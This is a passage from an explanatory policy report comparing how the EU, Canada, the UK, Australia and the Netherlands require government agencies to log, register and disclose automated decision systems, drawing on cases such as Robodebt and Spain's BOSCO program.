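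Agencies with older systems have more time to comply. If a system is already in use on 2 December 2027, the Act applies to it only once someone significantly changes its design. For systems meant for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. An agency that starts using a risk model in November 2027 and leaves its design alone could run it for two years and eight months without the Act's logging duties. The exemption also covers a second agency that buys the same unchanged model in 2028, because eligibility depends on when the first copy went into use.

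### Which programs the AI Act covers

The AI Act's logging duties, like its right to an explanation, do not cover programs that only follow rules written by people, so they would probably not have applied to Robodebt or MiDAS. But the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count some expert systems as AI, including early medical diagnosis programs that drew conclusions from knowledge supplied by doctors. A claimant's lawyer could argue that a long chain of if-then fraud rules does much the same. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

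A second dispute is whether the Act covers simple statistical methods. The guidelines exclude systems that improve or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods", and name linear and logistic regression as examples. Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an application contains an error, so an agency could use it to produce risk scores. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that the Act does cover logistic regression used to judge who is eligible for benefits.

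The council's reading fits better with what the Commission has since proposed. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat a score that predicts fraud among benefit applicants as high-risk. They also treat a system that only flags applications for a person to investigate as high-risk, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The Dutch risk classification model flagged applications in this way.

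The draft even includes a chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions about one person's application for care. An agency would have to keep logs of that chatbot, even though the caseworker can reject its advice, but might not have to keep logs of a fixed-rule program that cancels payments by itself. The requirement depends on how the program was built, although a wrongly cancelled payment does the same harm whichever kind of program cancels it.

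The draft lists unemployment, housing and family benefits as essential but leaves out tax remission because it is not itself a benefit. If a government replaced a childcare benefit with a tax reduction of the same value, a model that selected parents for checks might no longer be high-risk under this heading.

### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada avoids most of these disputes by using a broader definition. The Treasury Board's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that federal departments use to assist or replace a human decision-maker. It names both rules-based systems and machine learning, so it would cover programs like MiDAS and Robodebt.

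Before a department puts a system into use, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels according to its likely effect on people. The department must publish the result, document the system's decisions and explain them to the people affected. Systems at the two highest levels need more human involvement. The directive leaves retention periods to the government's general rules on records. At first, it applied only to systems that departments built or bought after April 2020, which left out many older ones.

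The United Kingdom focuses on publication. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The record names the responsible team and describes the tool's purpose, data and risks, and the role of staff. It does not describe individual cases, so it would not help Ruth find out why she received a demand. The standard covers AI, statistical models and "complex algorithms", so departments may be able to leave out a tool that simply compares wages with a limit.

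The UK standard is government policy, not an Act of Parliament. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tried to put similar duties into law. His *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* would have required public authorities to assess the impact of their systems and adopt transparency standards. It passed from the Lords to the Commons but had not become law by May 2026.

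### Australia before its new framework

Australia has no general law on automated decisions, although the Royal Commission into Robodebt recommended one in 2023. Agencies instead work under several partial rules.

The oldest relevant law is the Freedom of Information Act 1982, which requires federal agencies to publish the information they use to make decisions affecting the public, and to keep it accurate and up to date. The information commissioner's office, the OAIC, considers that this includes the use of automated decisions and plans to say so explicitly in its guidelines. This applies to simple calculators as well as machine learning.

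Section 10 of the same Act also bars an agency from disadvantaging someone by applying an unpublished rule if the person could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage by knowing about the rule. A Robodebt recipient might have relied on this section if they would have sent in payslips had the department disclosed that it averaged wages. But they would first have had to discover that averaging was the cause.

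A second duty takes effect on 10 December 2026. *Know your ADM* (Wright, 2026) explains that organisations will have to disclose when a system uses personal information to make, or substantially help make, decisions that significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The duty extends beyond high-risk AI and also applies to federal agencies. However, agencies can meet it with a general statement in a privacy policy, and it does not require them to record anything about individual cases.

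The government's AI policy also requires agencies to keep an internal register of their uses of AI, assess the impact of those uses and name an accountable official, according to *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026). The policy does not apply to most automated decisions in government, because they use no AI. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide does cover simple programs, but it is voluntary.

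Gadens' *Government announces AI consumer safety priorities* (2026) reports that on 20 July 2026 the government promised a framework for all federal agencies as part of a joint statement on AI safety. The Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, leads the work. In The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules*, the industry minister, Tim Ayres, described the aim as transparency and a clear code of practice across the public service. The promise came a year and a half after the Attorney-General's Department finished consulting the public on such a framework. It does not yet oblige anyone to keep a record.

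### Kate Chaney's bill

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own proposal on 7 September 2026. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes it as a single standard for the whole of government, under which agencies would disclose where they use automation, humans could override high-risk decisions, and people would have a right to fast review. The Commonwealth Ombudsman would oversee a public register of the systems, according to her *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

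The policy paper behind the bill says Chaney wants agencies to publish details of how each system works, such as the weights it gives to different factors and the results of tests before launch. Agencies would also tell people when automation played a part in a decision and give reasons in plain English, with a technical explanation on request. The paper covers fixed rules as well as AI. It proposes no minimum period for keeping records of individual decisions, which are the records an investigator needs most.

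Chaney would allow exceptions for commercial secrets and for details that would help people cheat. The second exception is reasonable for a model that selects cases for fraud checks, since a dishonest claimant could use the weights to avoid selection. But that exception is a poor reason to hide a rule that decides what someone is owed, because parliament has already published the law the rule is supposed to apply.

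| Duty | What the agency must do | Minimum period for records of decisions | Who may look | Are fixed-rule programs covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Keep logs and register its use of the system | Six months | Regulators can see logs, and the public can see the register | Mostly not |
| Canada's directive | Document decisions and publish an impact assessment | None in the directive | The public can see the assessment | Yes |
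| UK transparency standard | Publish a description of each tool | None | The public | Only if complex |
| Australia's Freedom of Information Act | Publish how it makes decisions | None for this purpose | The public | Yes |
| Australia's privacy law, from 10 December 2026 | Describe automated decisions in its privacy policy | None for this purpose | The public | Yes |
| Chaney's policy paper | Publish a register and system details, and explain decisions | None proposed | The public, with independent oversight | Yes |

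The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that Chaney told parliament the government had accepted the Royal Commission's recommendations on automation but had not carried them out. The article also says the government had still not committed to safeguards, which overlooks the July announcement. The government holds a majority in the lower house, so Chaney's bill cannot pass there without its support.

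### Nine Dutch algorithms

Auditors have tested how well agencies can account for their systems, but have seldom traced individual decisions. The Netherlands Court of Audit published the best-known review, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government*, in May 2022. The court chose simple and complex algorithms from different public bodies. As the central government's auditor, it could examine internal documents and question staff.

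Three of the nine algorithms met all the auditor's basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks that included bias, poor control over the algorithm's performance and unauthorised access to data. Two agencies had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms to suppliers without agreeing on who was responsible for what. One of these agencies could not check for itself whether the software that assessed passport photographs was working properly.

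The main obstacle was therefore missing agreements and controls. The audit did not establish how many people had received a wrong decision, and its sample of nine cannot represent the whole government. But three of the nine passed, which shows that an agency can meet such requirements and weakens the argument that they are impractical.

In October 2024 the same court counted 433 AI systems at 70 government organisations and found only 5% of them in the public Dutch algorithm register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. Registration was still voluntary for most of them, so the 5% reflects how little agencies publish when they are not required to.

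### What Australian agencies disclose

In October 2025 the OAIC tested how much agencies publish under an existing duty. It found 64 statutes that allow automated decisions and reviewed the 23 agencies that can rely on them. Its reviewers read each agency's website, AI statement and publication plan, and searched for keywords as a member of the public might, but did not ask the agencies anything.

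All 23 agencies published some of the information the Freedom of Information Act requires. Four disclosed that they used automated decision-making, nine mentioned the subject without confirming any use, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on when or how to automate. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* names the four that disclosed their use as the tax office, Services Australia and the departments for health and veterans' affairs. None of the four clearly explained how they used automation.

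Of the 23 agencies with permission to automate decisions, four disclosed that they were doing so. This is not a compliance rate, because an agency with permission might not use it. News reports and other outside sources suggested that two more were automating decisions without disclosing it, and the reviewers found no evidence either way for the remaining 17. Four of the six probable users had therefore disclosed their use of automation. The article on Chaney's website wrongly says that at least 23 agencies were using automated decisions.

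The OAIC could not have found a faulty rule by this method because no agency had published its rules in enough detail. The public could also learn little from disclosure about whether a system was lawful. Services Australia was among the four agencies that made disclosures, yet it had taken part in the unlawful cancellations of job-seekers' payments.

An agency's statement about AI can mislead readers about its simpler programs. The Medical Republic's *Automated decision-making transparency slammed by OAIC* reports that one agency said it used no AI in its decisions, but the OAIC found that its website calculated fees automatically. The statement may have been accurate, but a member of the public who wanted to know whether a computer had set their fee would still have drawn the wrong conclusion.

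### A count in Britain and a court order in Spain

In its March 2025 report *Use of AI in Government*, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the slow progress on transparency records. Only 33 were online that January, it reported, almost a year after the government had made them compulsory for departments. The compliance rate cannot be calculated from this figure alone, because it does not include the number of tools that should have had a record.

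In a rare case, a Spanish court forced the government to disclose the source code of a simple program. The program, BOSCO, uses rules written by people to check who qualifies for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, had found that BOSCO rejected some eligible applicants. Civio asked for the source code in 2018. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and lower courts upheld the refusal.

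In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the code, a record it had all along but kept secret. Civio had already found signs of faulty rules without the code, but it could not show where in the program they were. People outside the government had to wait seven years for access to the code, which decides every case in a program like this.

### Do these duties change decisions?

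Supporters argue that an agency makes better decisions when others can see how it makes them. The OAIC adds that people cannot properly contest a result if they do not know how the agency reached it. The BOSCO case supports this, because outsiders found errors that the agency had not corrected. Registration may also help inside an agency, since officials must find out which systems they run before they can list them.

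Critics reply that agencies may simply produce more documents. The EU partly accepted this argument in 2026. In an amending regulation, it described compliance as more burdensome than expected and shortened the registration form for systems that are on the high-risk list but that suppliers judge to pose no significant risk. Suppliers must still register these systems and document the reasons for their judgment, and authorities can ask to see that documentation.

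A published description can also be false. If the senior Australian officials who relied on policy documents had used them to fill in a register entry, they would have told the public about human checks that did not exist. Auditors can find such errors only if they compare the entry with the code and with records of real cases, as Deloitte's reviewers tried to do.

Accurate information may change nothing if nobody can act on it. Chaney's paper describes a program that sets the level of home support for older Australians. An assessor examined each person and entered the results, but could not change the program's decision. A reviewer could only assess the person again and re-enter the answers. Even if a log had recorded every wrong result, the people affected would still have received too little help.

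The government eventually let staff override results that were "clearly incorrect". By Chaney's account, this took many complaints, an investigation by the Ombudsman and a revolt in the Senate. Public knowledge of the problem therefore helped, but slowly, and only because other institutions had the power to press for a change. This is why Chaney's bill combines the register with a power to override and a right to review.

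In Chaney's survey of 761 people in her constituency, nearly 85% wanted to be told when automation affected a decision and nearly 65% wanted agencies to publish how each system works. These results add little to the argument because they don't show what the duties achieve, and people who answer a politician's survey on this subject are probably more worried about it than most.

None of these audits measured whether an agency made fewer wrong decisions after it began to log or publish more. The compliance figures mainly show that agencies publish little when nobody checks. Under the EU's new dates, some agencies will have to keep logs from December 2027, while others run older systems without that duty until August 2030. Researchers could learn more by comparing how often each group's decisions are overturned on appeal and how long each group takes to find the cause of a wrong decision. They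 would have to account for the possibility that the newer systems are also better built.
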